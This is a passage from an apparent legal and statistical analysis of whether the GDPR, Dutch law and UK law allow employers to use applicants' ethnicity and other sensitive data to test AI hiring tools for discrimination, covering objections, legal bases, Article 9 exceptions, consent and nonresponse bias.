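When a controller processes people's data on the basis of legitimate interests, they can object under Article 21 on grounds relating to their particular situation. The firm must tell applicants about this right clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them. If someone objects, the firm must stop using their data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

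A firm will find it hard to show compelling grounds for keeping any one person's data. In a test on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, removing one woman changes the ratio of women's to men's selection rates by about 0.001. But the same reasoning applies to every objector, and many objections together can change the result. Suppose the tool selects 500 men and 400 women, and 60 of the rejected women object successfully. The selection rate for women rises from 400 in 1,000 to 400 in 940, and the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The tool now appears to pass the four-fifths threshold comfortably, although its decisions have not changed.

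Rejected applicants may well be more likely to object than those who got an interview. The firm can reduce the resulting distortion by computing the totals soon after each selection round and then deleting the labels, since the right to object does not apply to totals that identify nobody. It can also report how many people it removed and whether the tool had selected them, if the numbers are large enough not to identify anyone.

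The EDPB's draft suggests that a controller could tip a close balancing test in its favour by letting people object without giving a reason. Doing so would strengthen the controller's legal basis, but its monitoring data would become less complete as people objected.

### Legal obligation and public task

If a law required the firm to run the test, the firm could rely on the legal obligation basis in Article 6(1)(c), and applicants would have no right to object under Article 21. Article 6(3) requires the obligation to come from EU or national law that binds the controller, serves a public interest and is proportionate.

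Whether equality law imposes such an obligation is arguable. The EU directives forbid indirect discrimination even if the employer did not intend it, and once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. An employer that relies on an opaque tool can hardly know that it is complying unless it measures the results. On this view, the ban on discrimination implies a duty to test.

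The stronger view is that the directives give employers a strong practical reason to test but no legal duty to do so. They prohibit a result and leave the means to the employer, who could also comply by using a simpler selection method or no AI tool at all. Legislators can impose such a duty when they want one. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 has member states require employers with at least 100 workers to report the pay gap between women and men, which they cannot do without data on sex, though it covers workers and not applicants. In March 2024 the Dutch Senate rejected a bill that would have obliged employers to adopt a written procedure for preventing discrimination in recruitment.

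The AI Act provides a stronger justification, at least for companies that develop hiring tools. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases. Article 72 also requires them to monitor their systems after release, and He and colleagues count checking for discriminatory outputs as part of that duty. But the article does not prescribe how to monitor, so the duty may not be specific enough for Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR.

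The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, imposes a broadly worded duty on platforms to protect the privacy, safety and security of minors. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), that duty can be a legal basis under Article 6(1)(c) if the controller demonstrates that the processing is necessary and proportionate. The EDPB added that platforms should not permanently store a user's age or age range on the basis of that duty alone. By analogy, a provider could rely on its monitoring duty to compare results by sex and age, but not to keep a permanent file of labels.

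The same guidelines deal with platforms that voluntarily look for illegal content. The EDPB's (2026) report on the public consultation noted support for its confirmation that legitimate interests may cover such investigations. The hiring firm is in a similar position if it only uses a tool that another company developed. The provider's duties under the AI Act do not bind it, so legitimate interests is the more natural basis for a test that it chooses to run. But He and colleagues note that hiring companies can be both provider and deployer, and a firm that built its own tool could rely on the provider's obligations.

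Article 6(1) bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks, so the body in van Bekkum's example that checks students' grants could not use this basis even to test for age bias. It would have to rely on public task, the basis in Article 6(1)(e), and show that the test is necessary for a task that EU or national law gives it. A law that requires the body to award grants correctly could be enough, since checking its fraud system for errors is part of doing so. Students could still object, because the right to object in Article 21 covers public task as well as legitimate interests.

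The position is less clear if a city council uses the hiring tool to recruit gardeners. The council could argue that it is acting as an ordinary employer, not performing a public task, and could therefore still rely on legitimate interests. That argument would fail if the council used the same tool to decide who receives a benefit.

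## Exceptions to the GDPR's ban other than consent

Besides a lawful basis under Article 6, the Amsterdam office needs one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2) before it can use applicants' ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation in a fairness test. Explicit consent is the best known, but applicants can seldom give it freely to an employer. Four others do not apply to the firm's test because they cover medical emergencies, health care, public health, and the members of religious, political and trade-union bodies.

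Five other exceptions could be relevant. Two of them, for data that a person has made public and for legal claims, need no further legislation. The other three, for employment law, substantial public interest, and research and statistics, depend on a further EU or national rule, so a test that is lawful in one member state may be unlawful in another. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that controllers must read all the exceptions narrowly.

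### Data that applicants have made public

Article 9(2)(e) lifts the ban for data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public". A job applicant must have done this herself, so a trade union's web page that names her as its new treasurer does not count. She must also have meant to reach the general public. In the Meta case (C-252/21), the Court of Justice held that people who click a "like" button make that information manifestly public only if they chose beforehand, with full knowledge, to show it to an unlimited number of people. A CV that an applicant sends to one employer does not meet that standard.

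The exception for data a person has made public covers only what that person published. An applicant whose public profile names her as chair of a society of Filipino engineers has made her chairmanship public. It is debatable whether she has also made her ethnic origin public, since the society may admit anyone. The exception plainly does not cover a firm's own estimate of her ethnic origin from her surname. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court held that a man's statement about his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion did not allow a platform to process other data about his orientation that came from outside apps and websites.

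Even where the exception applies, it yields a poor sample. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 A applicants and 40 of the 1,000 B applicants state their ethnicity on open profiles, and that the tool selects 30 of those 50 and 24 of those 40. Both selection rates are 60 per cent, so their ratio is 1.0, although it is 0.80 among all 2,000 applicants. People with public profiles may have stronger CVs. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.71 to 1.40, so the firm could not detect the real gap or rule it out.

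### Legal claims

Article 9(2)(f) permits processing that is necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Recital 52 extends this to administrative and out-of-court procedures. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the exception covers concrete cases and not possible future claims, so an employer could not rely on it for testing its tool now to avoid discrimination suits later. If the exception covered possible claims, almost any employer could use it to keep almost any sensitive data.

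But if a rejected applicant from group B brings a claim and the burden of proof shifts to the firm, selection rates by ethnicity may be the firm's best evidence. For example, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, gave the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam the chance to prove that its exam-monitoring software had not discriminated against a student with dark skin. To prove that with figures, the university would have to compare how the software performed for students with different skin colours.

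The word "necessary" still limits what the firm may collect. A claim about one vacancy does not justify labelling five years of applicants, and the firm has no reason under this exception to keep the labels after the case ends. One person's claim also might not justify recording the ethnicity of hundreds of other applicants who have no part in it. A court might prefer that an independent expert hold the labels and report only the totals.

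The claimant can rely on the same exception, but she usually has no data about other applicants. In C-415/10 (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, though a national court may take into account the employer's refusal to give any information.

This exception therefore helps the firm with evidence after a dispute has begun, but does not allow it to test the tool before release. A Dutch amendment of 2026 replaced the word for "substantiation" in the national version of the exception with the word for "defence". The new wording is clearer for an employer that has been taken to court, but it does not cover claims that nobody has made.

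### Employment law

Article 9(2)(b) covers processing that is necessary for obligations or rights in employment, social security and social protection law. Hiring seems to fit this exception because the ban on discrimination in recruitment belongs to that field, but EU law, national law or a collective agreement must also authorise the processing and provide safeguards.

Dutch law uses this exception for health data only. Article 30 of the Dutch act that implements the GDPR (in Legislationline's unofficial English translation) lets employers process health data to carry out rules or agreements that make benefits depend on a person's health, or to support employees during illness or work disability. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applies this strictly and fined the company CP&A for violating the privacy of sick employees. Comparing the selection rates of disabled and non-disabled applicants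 serves neither purpose, and Article 30 does not cover ethnicity.

*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) concludes that recruiters will rarely meet the conditions for either this exception or explicit consent. The paper considers this a problem when sensitive data are strictly necessary to detect discrimination.

Unions and employers could in principle use a collective agreement to permit a fairness test, specify who holds the labels and set a date for deletion. But it is doubtful that an agreement about employees could bind job applicants. The Court of Justice also held in C-65/23 (2024) that such agreements must respect the GDPR's general requirements, including Article 9, and that national courts can review whether the processing is necessary, even if the parties have agreed that it is.

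### Substantial public interest

Article 9(2)(g) allows organizations to process sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest, but it leaves legislators to decide which purposes qualify. The processing must be based on an EU or national law that is proportionate to its aim, respects the essence of the right to data protection and contains specific safeguards. A firm testing its hiring for ethnic discrimination therefore cannot rely on this exception without identifying such a law, even though few people would deny that preventing such discrimination is a substantial public interest.

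The Dutch act contains several such rules. Article 23 lifts the ban when processing is necessary to meet an obligation under international law. The UN convention against racial discrimination obliges states to review policies that create or perpetuate such discrimination, so the body that checks students' grants could argue that testing its fraud system for ethnic bias is part of that review. The convention does not require authorities to record individuals' ethnicity, however, which weakens the argument. The hiring firm cannot make this argument, since the convention binds states, not private employers.

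Article 23 also lets certain public bodies process sensitive data for their statutory tasks. The *Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming* (Staatsblad, 2026), a Dutch amending act, added the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to these bodies. The change took effect on 1 September 2026 (Staatsblad, *Besluit van 9 juli 2026 tot vaststelling van het tijdstip van inwerkingtreding*, 2026). The Institute can now use applicants' ethnicity, with safeguards against disproportionate intrusion, when its tasks require it, such as when investigating a complaint about the hiring tool.

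The same act allows temporary commissions and advisory bodies set up by the government to process sensitive data. The instrument that creates the commission must describe a task of substantial public interest and include safeguards, and asking for consent must be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Before it dissolves, the commission must also report how it used the data. A minister could therefore appoint a commission to examine a suspect algorithm, but a private employer cannot appoint one for itself.

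### Research and statistics

Article 9(2)(j) permits processing that is necessary for scientific research or statistics, again on the basis of EU or national law. The processing must also follow Article 89(1), which requires safeguards such as pseudonymisation. Researchers must use data that no longer identify anyone if they can reach their goal that way.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius observe that Dutch law has no exception under this heading for fighting discrimination. It does have a general one, in Article 24 of the implementing act, so the firm's test deserves a closer look. Article 24 sets four conditions, and the controller must meet all of them:

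- The processing is necessary for research or statistics in line with Article 89(1).
- The research serves a public interest.
- Asking for explicit consent is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.
- Safeguards prevent a disproportionate intrusion into people's privacy.

The firm could meet the first condition, at least for testing and monitoring, because a table of selection rates is a statistic. It could meet the fourth by coding the records and deleting them early. The public-interest condition is harder to meet. The GDPR's recitals define scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work, but when an employer tests its own tool and keeps the results private, the test mainly benefits that employer.

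The firm probably cannot meet the condition on consent, because it has the email addresses of all 2,000 applicants and could ask them in an afternoon. It might reply that applicants cannot give valid consent to an employer, so asking for it is "impossible". Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a way to avoid the imbalance of power, which is to ask rejected applicants after the job is filled. They point out that too many refusals would make the sample unrepresentative, but Article 24 excuses a researcher only when asking is impossible or too laborious.

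A university that studies hiring tools at forty employers, using ten-year-old records with out-of-date addresses, has a much better case because it would publish its findings, and tracing thousands of former applicants could well take disproportionate effort. The employers would also need their own grounds to collect the labels or pass them on.

Bias correction fits this exception badly, because statistical data must not be used to support decisions about a particular person. If the firm retrains the tool on the labels and then uses it to score new applicants, the labels are much more closely linked to individual decisions.

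### What British and Dutch law allow

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the exception for substantial public interest. This exception needs a specific rule in UK law, and Paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the *Data Protection Act 2018* provides one. It permits processing that is necessary to identify or keep under review whether groups enjoy equality of opportunity or treatment, if the aim is to enable that equality "to be promoted or maintained".

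The London office can therefore record its applicants' ethnicity without their consent and compute the ratio every quarter. It needs a lawful basis under Article 6, such as legitimate interests, and a policy document that explains how it complies with data protection principles and when it deletes the data. The condition covers data on ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and sexual orientation, all of which matter in discrimination law. Of these, the Amsterdam office struggles most with ethnicity.

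The British rule has three further limits. The office may not process the data for measures or decisions about a particular applicant, or if the processing is likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. An applicant can also give written notice, without giving a reason, that the office must stop using her data, and the office then has a reasonable period to comply.

Fairness testing and monitoring fit these terms well. The office could also use the labels to find which feature causes a gap, because that still identifies unequal treatment. It is less certain that the office could train a corrected model on the labels, since the rule covers identifying and reviewing inequality, with promoting equality only as the further aim. Setting a different cut-off for each ethnic group would plainly breach the ban on decisions about individuals. The rule does not cover general model training.

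British public bodies that must publish equality information have an added reason to collect such data. *The Public Sector Equality Duty and data protection* (2024), from Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, explains how authorities in England, Scotland and Wales can do so lawfully. The Commission calls the practice equality monitoring.

Article 25 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR lets an organisation process data revealing ethnic origin in two situations. The first is to identify a person, if the organisation cannot avoid using the data for that purpose. The second is positive action, which means preferential treatment for members of a minority group to remove or reduce a real disadvantage. The wording matches the government's bill in the Tweede Kamer's *Uitvoeringswet Algemene verordening gegevensbescherming* (2017), and the 2026 amendments did not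 change it.

| | British paragraph 8 | Dutch rule on positive action |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether groups receive equal treatment | To give a minority group preference |
| Permitted data | Ethnicity, beliefs, health, sexual orientation | Country of birth of the person, parents or grandparents, or other criteria laid down by law |
| Decisions about individuals | Forbidden | The point of the rule |
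| Written objection | Ends the processing after a reasonable period | Ends the processing |

The Amsterdam office could record that an applicant's grandmother was born in Suriname in order to favour her, if equality law allows the preference, but not in order to find out whether its tool disadvantages people of Surinamese descent.

The positive-action rule requires the processing to be necessary for granting a preference. On a narrow reading, this excludes a firm that only wants to know whether its tool is fair, because its test may end with no preference. The firm might argue that it cannot justify a preference until it has measured the disadvantage, so the measurement is part of positive action. That argument might convince a court if the firm had already planned a preference scheme and needed the figures to design it. Even then, the criteria would limit the test, because birthplaces that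 go back only as far as grandparents do not identify people whose families migrated earlier.

In 2020 the Dutch Minister for Legal Protection told parliament that the cabinet intended to let developers of algorithmic models process sensitive data in specific cases to counter discrimination. The 2026 act created new exceptions for insolvency trustees and temporary commissions, among others, but none for that purpose. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found exceptions similar to the British one in at least six other places outside the EU: Bahrain, Curaçao, Ghana, Jersey, Sint Maarten and South Africa. Curaçao and Sint Maarten belong to the Kingdom of the Netherlands, whose European part has no such exception.

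### Does the GDPR need a new exception?

In 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the GDPR in most circumstances prevented organisations from using special-category data to check AI for discrimination, because consent was often invalid and the other exceptions required laws that did not exist. They saw good arguments both for and against new legislation to allow such use.

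The ban exists partly to prevent discrimination. A 1973 Council of Europe resolution advised against recording information that might lead to unfair discrimination. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* describes this as preventive protection, since an organisation that does not know a person's ethnicity cannot discriminate against her because of it. This works fairly well against a prejudiced recruiter but badly against a model that relies on proxies, because the employer's ignorance then hides the discrimination without preventing it. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) also argues that the ban both contributes to equality and makes discrimination harder to mitigate.

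The main argument for an exception is that it would let organisations test their systems and repair some of them. A firm that could not repair its hiring tool could at least stop using it. Regulators would also find it easier to inspect an employer that had recorded its applicants' ethnicity, and outside researchers could check the results if the employer shared its data. For completeness, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius also list the argument that some people might trust an employer more if they knew that it tested its tool. They consider this argument weak, and they find the opposite claim, that people trust organisations more if those organisations don't collect such data, equally weak.

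Their objections to an exception include applicants' unease, the risk of leaks, the risk that firms will use fairness testing as a pretext to collect data, and the limits of bias correction. The unease has legal weight because the Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights both treat storage itself as an interference with privacy, even if nobody ever looks at the file. To compute one ratio, the firm must keep 2,000 people's ethnicity on file, including the many applicants whom the tool treated fairly. The firm might later use the file for other purposes, such as personalised marketing, and the police might demand access to it.

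These dangers are serious, but they are a stronger argument against a wide exception than against a narrow one. A rule that forbids other uses, limits who may see the labels and requires their deletion reduces the risk of leaks and misuse. It does less for applicants who simply do not want an employer to know their religion or sexual orientation. British law helps those applicants by letting them stop the processing by written notice, though this makes the test somewhat less accurate.

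Passing a fairness test can also give false assurance. Suppose the tool selects half of the men and half of the women in group A. In group B, it selects 360 of 600 men and 120 of 400 women, or 48 per cent overall. The ratio between the two groups' selection rates is 0.96, so the firm reports a good result. But the tool selects only 30 per cent of group B women, which is 0.60 times the rate for group A women. An exception that let firms collect ethnicity data without addressing the quality of their tests could leave these women worse off, because the firm would have a favourable figure to show a regulator.

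Some specialists in discrimination law see less need for a new rule. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite Farkas, Alidadi and Al-Zubaidi, who seem to suggest that the GDPR does not prevent organisations from collecting sensitive data to fight discrimination. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius respond by checking each exception for the specific law it depends on. The disagreement may come partly from different examples. Al-Zubaidi writes about ethnic statistics and Alidadi about equality data in general, for which national research rules may well provide a legal ground. A private employer that records the ethnicity of each named applicant has no comparable ground in Dutch law.

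A more recent objection, from Ruohonen (2024) in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, is that the AI Act has largely met the demand for a new exception. The paper considers several scenarios in which software engineers find bias in a recruitment system and want to correct it with additional personal data. Consent does not work in these scenarios, but using data on sex and age causes little difficulty. For ethnicity, Ruohonen relies on substantial public interest together with the AI Act's conditions.

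That conclusion supports Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius more than it contradicts them. The substantial public interest exception applies in Ruohonen's scenario only because the AI Act provides the kind of specific law that was missing in 2023. Article 4a has since replaced the provision that Ruohonen analysed. Ruohonen also notes that some member states' discrimination laws protect more attributes than EU law does. Belgium, Croatia, Finland and France, for example, protect trade union membership. A national exception copied from the British paragraph would not allow an employer in those countries to test for bias against union members, because the British list omits trade union membership.

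*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that it remained unclear how the AI Act's exception would interact with the GDPR, and so uses a method that looks for unequal treatment without demographic data.

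## Consent and what it does to an algorithmic audit

If no other exception in Article 9(2) fits, the Amsterdam office can still ask applicants for permission to use their ethnicity. Explicit consent lifts the ban without further legislation, and van Bekkum describes it as the one exception in the GDPR itself that sometimes suits work on bias. But applicants can seldom refuse an employer freely, so their consent is often invalid. Even valid consent covers only the people who give it, and the test can give the wrong answer if they fared differently from those who refused.

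### What the firm has to ask

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. For special-category data it must also be explicit, so an applicant has to state expressly that she agrees. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), a tick box is enough if its text clearly expresses consent, but not if it reads "It is clear to me that my data will be processed". An email, an electronic signature or a recorded phone call can also be enough. By the same reasoning, an applicant who fills in an optional ethnicity field has supplied the data without explicitly consenting to its use, so the firm needs a separate consent statement next to the field.

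Consent must be specific to each purpose. A firm that wants to test the tool, monitor it for two years and retrain it on the labels has three purposes, and an applicant must be able to agree to the test and refuse the retraining. If the firm adds a purpose later, it must ask again. For her consent to be informed, she must know who the controllers are, what they will do with her data and that she can withdraw consent. The firm must be able to prove each consent for as long as the processing lasts.

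The EDPB points out that consent does not legitimise collecting data that the purpose does not require. A firm that tests only for ethnic bias therefore cannot add a question about religion just because applicants are willing to answer it.

### Why applicants, employees and claimants can seldom refuse

Consent is not free if people have no real choice, feel compelled or will suffer for refusing. The EDPB therefore considers it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of "current or future employees". An applicant asked for her ethnicity on a form may worry that leaving the question blank will look evasive, or that an answer will count against her. She may feel this pressure even if the recruiters never see her answer, because she cannot know that they won't.

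Existing employees can consent only in exceptional circumstances, when they would face no adverse consequences whether they agree or refuse. The EDPB gives the example of a film crew recording in part of an office, where staff who do not want to appear get an equivalent desk elsewhere for the day. Employees who refuse are harder to protect in an audit of a promotion tool, because the personnel department would hold the answers, and in a team of eight a manager might work out who had refused.

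Benefit claimants are in a similar position because recital 43 of the GDPR treats consent to a public authority as unlikely to be free. If the grants body in van Bekkum's example asks a student for her ethnicity, she depends on her grant and may think that refusing will make her look like a fraudster. People can still freely consent to an authority's request when little is at stake. A municipality can email residents about roadworks with their consent, because those who decline lose no service and can read the same information elsewhere.

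Asking rejected applicants for consent after the employer has filled the vacancy, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe, removes much of the pressure to agree. More pressure remains if the employer is large and the applicant hopes to apply again.

### When someone withdraws

A person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. The EDPB gives the example of a festival that breaks this rule by collecting consent with one click on a website but accepting withdrawals only by telephone during office hours. Processing before the withdrawal remains lawful. After it, the controller must stop the processing, and must delete the data unless another purpose with its own lawful basis justifies keeping them.

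When an applicant withdraws consent, the firm has to remove her label from the stored test set and leave her out of the next quarter's ratio. The GDPR makes no exception for scientific research. An outside auditor who reruns the old test on the reduced file will then get a slightly different figure from the published one. To find her row, the firm must also keep the key that links codes to names. If it deletes all labels soon after computing the totals, it avoids both problems but cannot later apply a different fairness metric to the same data.

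A published result can stay public after an applicant withdraws consent, because the firm computed the ratio lawfully and the totals behind it identify nobody. Small groups are an exception, because if a table shows that the tool rejected the only applicant from a particular minority, colleagues or relatives may recognise her. The firm would then have to merge that row with another.

If an applicant withdraws consent after the firm has used her data to correct a model, the training remains lawful. Whether the firm must also change the model depends on how much of her data is still in it. If the firm used the ethnicity labels to calculate one weight for each group, nothing about her as an individual remains. A large model trained on whole application files may memorise parts of them. If somebody could extract her ethnicity from it, the firm would still be processing that information after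 she withdrew. In either case, the firm must leave her data out of the next round of correction.

The firm cannot avoid these effects by switching to another legal ground later. A controller must choose its ground before it collects the data, and the EDPB calls it fundamentally unfair to tell people that processing is based on consent while relying on another ground. A firm that believes Article 4a of the AI Act covers its test should rely on that article from the start. Asking for consent and then using the data of people who refused would mislead them.

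### How voluntary answers can reverse the result

In the running example, the tool selects 500 of 1,000 A applicants and 400 of 1,000 B applicants, a ratio of 0.80. Suppose the firm knows the ethnicity only of those who answer. Half of the selected A applicants answer, and so do half of the rejected ones. Among B applicants, 60 per cent of those selected answer, but only 30 per cent of those rejected do.

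| | Selected | Rejected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All A applicants | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| A applicants who answered | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| All B applicants | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| B applicants who answered | 240 | 180 | 57% |

B's measured rate is 240 out of 420, or 57 per cent, so the tool appears to favour the group it disadvantages. A standard significance test would support this false conclusion, since a gap of that size would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100. The overall response rates, 50 per cent for A and 42 per cent for B, look unremarkable.

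The size of the distortion follows from a simple relation between odds, meaning the number selected divided by the number rejected:

measured odds = true odds × (share of selected who answer ÷ share of rejected who answer)

For B, the true odds of selection are 400/600, or 0.67. Selected applicants are twice as likely to answer, so the measured odds are 1.33, a selection rate of 57 per cent. The overall response rate does not affect this result. If only 6 per cent of selected and 3 per cent of rejected B applicants answered, the expected figure would still be 57 per cent.

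The error can also go the other way, because rejected applicants who suspect discrimination may be especially keen to answer. If 30 per cent of selected and 60 per cent of rejected B applicants responded, B's measured selection rate would be 25 per cent and the ratio 0.50. The ratio can be wrong even when the two groups behave the same way. If selected applicants in both groups answer at 60 per cent and rejected ones at 30, the measured rates are 67 per cent for A and 57 per cent for B. The ratio is then 0.86, which passes the four-fifths threshold.

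Some evidence suggests that willingness to disclose varies by group. In *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot survey of the AI community, people were less likely to state their sexual orientation than other parts of their identity. Among those who withheld it but gave their race, 17 were Black or African-American and 18 were White, a markedly different racial mix from the whole sample. These numbers are too small to estimate the difference, and the survey concerned disclosure in general, not job applications.

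In Los Angeles, the firm needs no consent to begin its test. Consent matters mainly after an applicant has limited the use of her sensitive data and the firm wants permission to use it again. Rejected applicants' greater tendency to withhold their data therefore distorts the result less. Suppose that 5 per cent of selected and 10 per cent of rejected B applicants limit the use of their data. The test then includes 380 selected and 540 rejected B applicants, a selection rate of 41 per cent. This is wrong by only one point, compared with 17 in the Amsterdam example. The advantage shrinks if many Californians leave the ethnicity field blank, which they are free to do.

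### How many answers the firm needs

Even if the people who answer are typical, a small number of them gives an imprecise figure. For a selection rate p measured on n answers, He and colleagues, who worked with the recruitment platform InfoJobs, use the usual approximate 95 per cent interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 answers from group B and a rate of 40 per cent, the margin is about 14 points either way. The true rate could be anywhere from 26 to 54 per cent, which includes group A's 50 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. He et al. mention that the Wilson interval may work better for small samples. Here it runs from 28 to 54 per cent, so 50 answers are still too few to tell the groups apart.

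Fifty answers from 1,000 applicants may not be unusually few. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 24 per cent of people shared social media data and 6.1 per cent shared data from a health app. Those rates are only a rough guide because they concern different data and requests. At those rates, 1,000 B applicants would give about 240 or 61 answers, with margins of error of 6 or 12 percentage points.

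Collecting more answers narrows the margin of error but does not reduce the bias that arises when selected and rejected people respond at different rates. In the reversed example, 420 answers from group B give an interval of 52 to 62 per cent, but the true rate is 40 per cent. If the firm published the margin of error without mentioning this bias, a wrong figure would look reliable.

### What statistical corrections assume

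He and colleagues discuss several ways to correct for missing answers. Each works only under an assumption about why people did not answer, and auditors cannot confirm that assumption from the answers alone.

The firm knows the result of every application, so it can reweight the responses, giving more weight to the kinds of applicant who answered less often. If 60 per cent of selected applicants and 30 per cent of rejected ones answer in both groups, each selected respondent counts as 1.67 people and each rejected one as 3.33. The weighted figures then match the true ones, 500 of 1,000 and 400 of 1,000, and the ratio is 0.80 again. This works because response depends only on the result, which the firm can see. In the reversed example, response also depends on ethnicity, so reweighting gives selection rates of 42 per cent for A and 49 per cent for B, and the tool still seems to favour B.

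The firm can estimate the ethnicity of people who did not answer by training a model on those who did, producing a single guess or a probability for each group. The method assumes that people who answered and people who did not are alike once their other characteristics match. It also raises a legal problem in Amsterdam, where an estimate of an identifiable applicant's ethnicity is itself special-category data, and the firm would be inferring what the applicant had declined to disclose. A proposal by He and colleagues would make the estimates only inside a protected computation that releases totals. This limits the risk of a leak, but the firm would still be processing data about people who had not agreed.

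**Bounds.** Without assuming anything about the people who did not answer, the firm can calculate the most extreme results that the data allow. In the reversed example, 410 selected and 670 rejected applicants did not give their ethnicity. If all 410 belonged to A and all 670 to B, the ratio of B's selection rate to A's would be 0.30. If all 410 belonged to B and all 670 to A, it would be about 3.7. He and colleagues warn that such ranges may be too wide to act on, and this one is compatible with almost any conclusion.

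A sensitivity analysis is more useful because it shows how large a difference in response rates would change the finding. If A's measured rate is correct, B's 57 per cent would fall to A's rate if selected B applicants were a third more likely to answer than rejected ones, and to the true 40 per cent if they were twice as likely. A difference of one third is plausible. The firm could publish the one-third figure beside the ratio so that an auditor could judge how far to trust B's apparent advantage.

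Incomplete labels may do less harm when a firm is choosing a bias-correction method. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) compared five such methods on prediction tasks built from US census survey data. Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the training step, and in some runs hid more of them for minorities. The recommended method changed in 37 per cent of comparisons, but it changed in 54 per cent when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sampled rows.

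That result is of limited use to the hiring firm. Tomar kept complete labels to measure each model's gaps, but the firm doesn't have complete labels. It might choose a sensible correction and then be unable to tell whether the correction worked.

### Consent through an independent third party

He and colleagues accept that a hiring company generally cannot rely on consent that candidates give it directly. They propose that candidates instead consent to an independent organisation, such as a research centre or a non-profit. The company would take no part in collecting the data, participation would be voluntary, and the organisation could use the answers only for fairness monitoring.

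The system also hides who took part. The recruitment site sends each candidate to a page run by the third party, which receives a code instead of her name. If she gives her ethnicity, the third party splits it into two random-looking halves and sends one to the employer. If she declines, it creates a dummy value and splits that too, so the employer receives a half for every candidate and cannot tell who answered. The employer and the third party then compute the totals together, using a cryptographic method that reveals neither half and leaves out the dummy values. If a candidate withdraws later, the third party can delete its half, and the employer can learn nothing about her from the half it still holds.

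He and colleagues give two different accounts of when the third party makes its request. In their legal analysis, it asks only after candidates have received their results, so candidates need not fear that an answer will affect the decision. In their description of the system, candidates go to the third party's page straight after they submit their applications. The timing matters for both the validity of consent and the accuracy of the test.

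Consent is freer when employers ask for it after the results, but this timing also allows the 60 and 30 per cent split, because applicants then know whether the tool rejected them. He and colleagues call the effect of hiring outcomes on willingness to share data an open question. Asking straight after the application prevents a rejection from influencing the answer, though confident candidates might still respond more often. It also puts more pressure on applicants, because they must trust that the employer cannot see their choice.

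The firm could reduce both problems by having the third party ask applicants after the firm has made its final decisions but before it announces them. Applicants' answers could no longer affect the outcome, and applicants would not yet know what the outcome was. The request would have to include a convincing explanation of this procedure, and the firm would have to follow it.

Using a third party may not settle the legal question, because the employer commissions the monitoring and decides its purpose, and so may be a joint controller with the third party. In C-25/17 (2018), the Court of Justice held that a religious community could be jointly responsible for notes that its members took while preaching from door to door, even if it had no access to them. If the employer is a joint controller, applicants are legally consenting to its processing too. But consent is invalid when it results from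 pressure, and an applicant has less reason to feel pressure from an employer that cannot learn her answer. Consent under this design is therefore much more likely to be valid than consent to a question on the application form. He and colleagues say that the design needs official guidance on who may act as the third party and how often monitoring should take place.

Their industrial trial cannot show how many candidates would agree, because it simulated the third party and used ages and genders that candidates had already given the platform. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues offer some evidence from a survey in which they asked 833 job seekers in Europe to choose one or neither from each of five pairs of hypothetical arrangements. The arrangements differed in seven respects, including who stored the data, what the monitoring was for and whether participants received a gift card worth up to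 five dollars.

When participants ranked the features of a data-sharing arrangement directly, they put those related to risk first, such as the type of data and how it was protected. When they chose between arrangements, the fairness aim and the payment influenced them more. They trusted research centres more than commercial companies, and they preferred having their data split between parties to having it only anonymised and encrypted. They were more willing to share when asked for more data, and when asked to let it be used to develop the system as well as to evaluate it. The researchers suspect that participants thought agreeing to such requests would contribute more to fairness. An employer that asked for more data for this reason would run into the rules on necessity and on separate consent for each purpose.

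Participants chose among hypothetical arrangements, so their choices do not predict a response rate. The choices suggest, however, that people who consent will differ from those who refuse. Participants who actively protected their privacy gave less weight to the fairness aim and the money. A better explanation or a gift card will probably not recruit them at the same rate as the others, and a gift card large enough to persuade them might make their consent less free.

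### Sony's consent-based image benchmark

Consent works better when people have no stake in the system under test. Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a collection of photographs, to measure bias in computer vision. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants submitted photographs of themselves through commercial data vendors and stated their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from a face.

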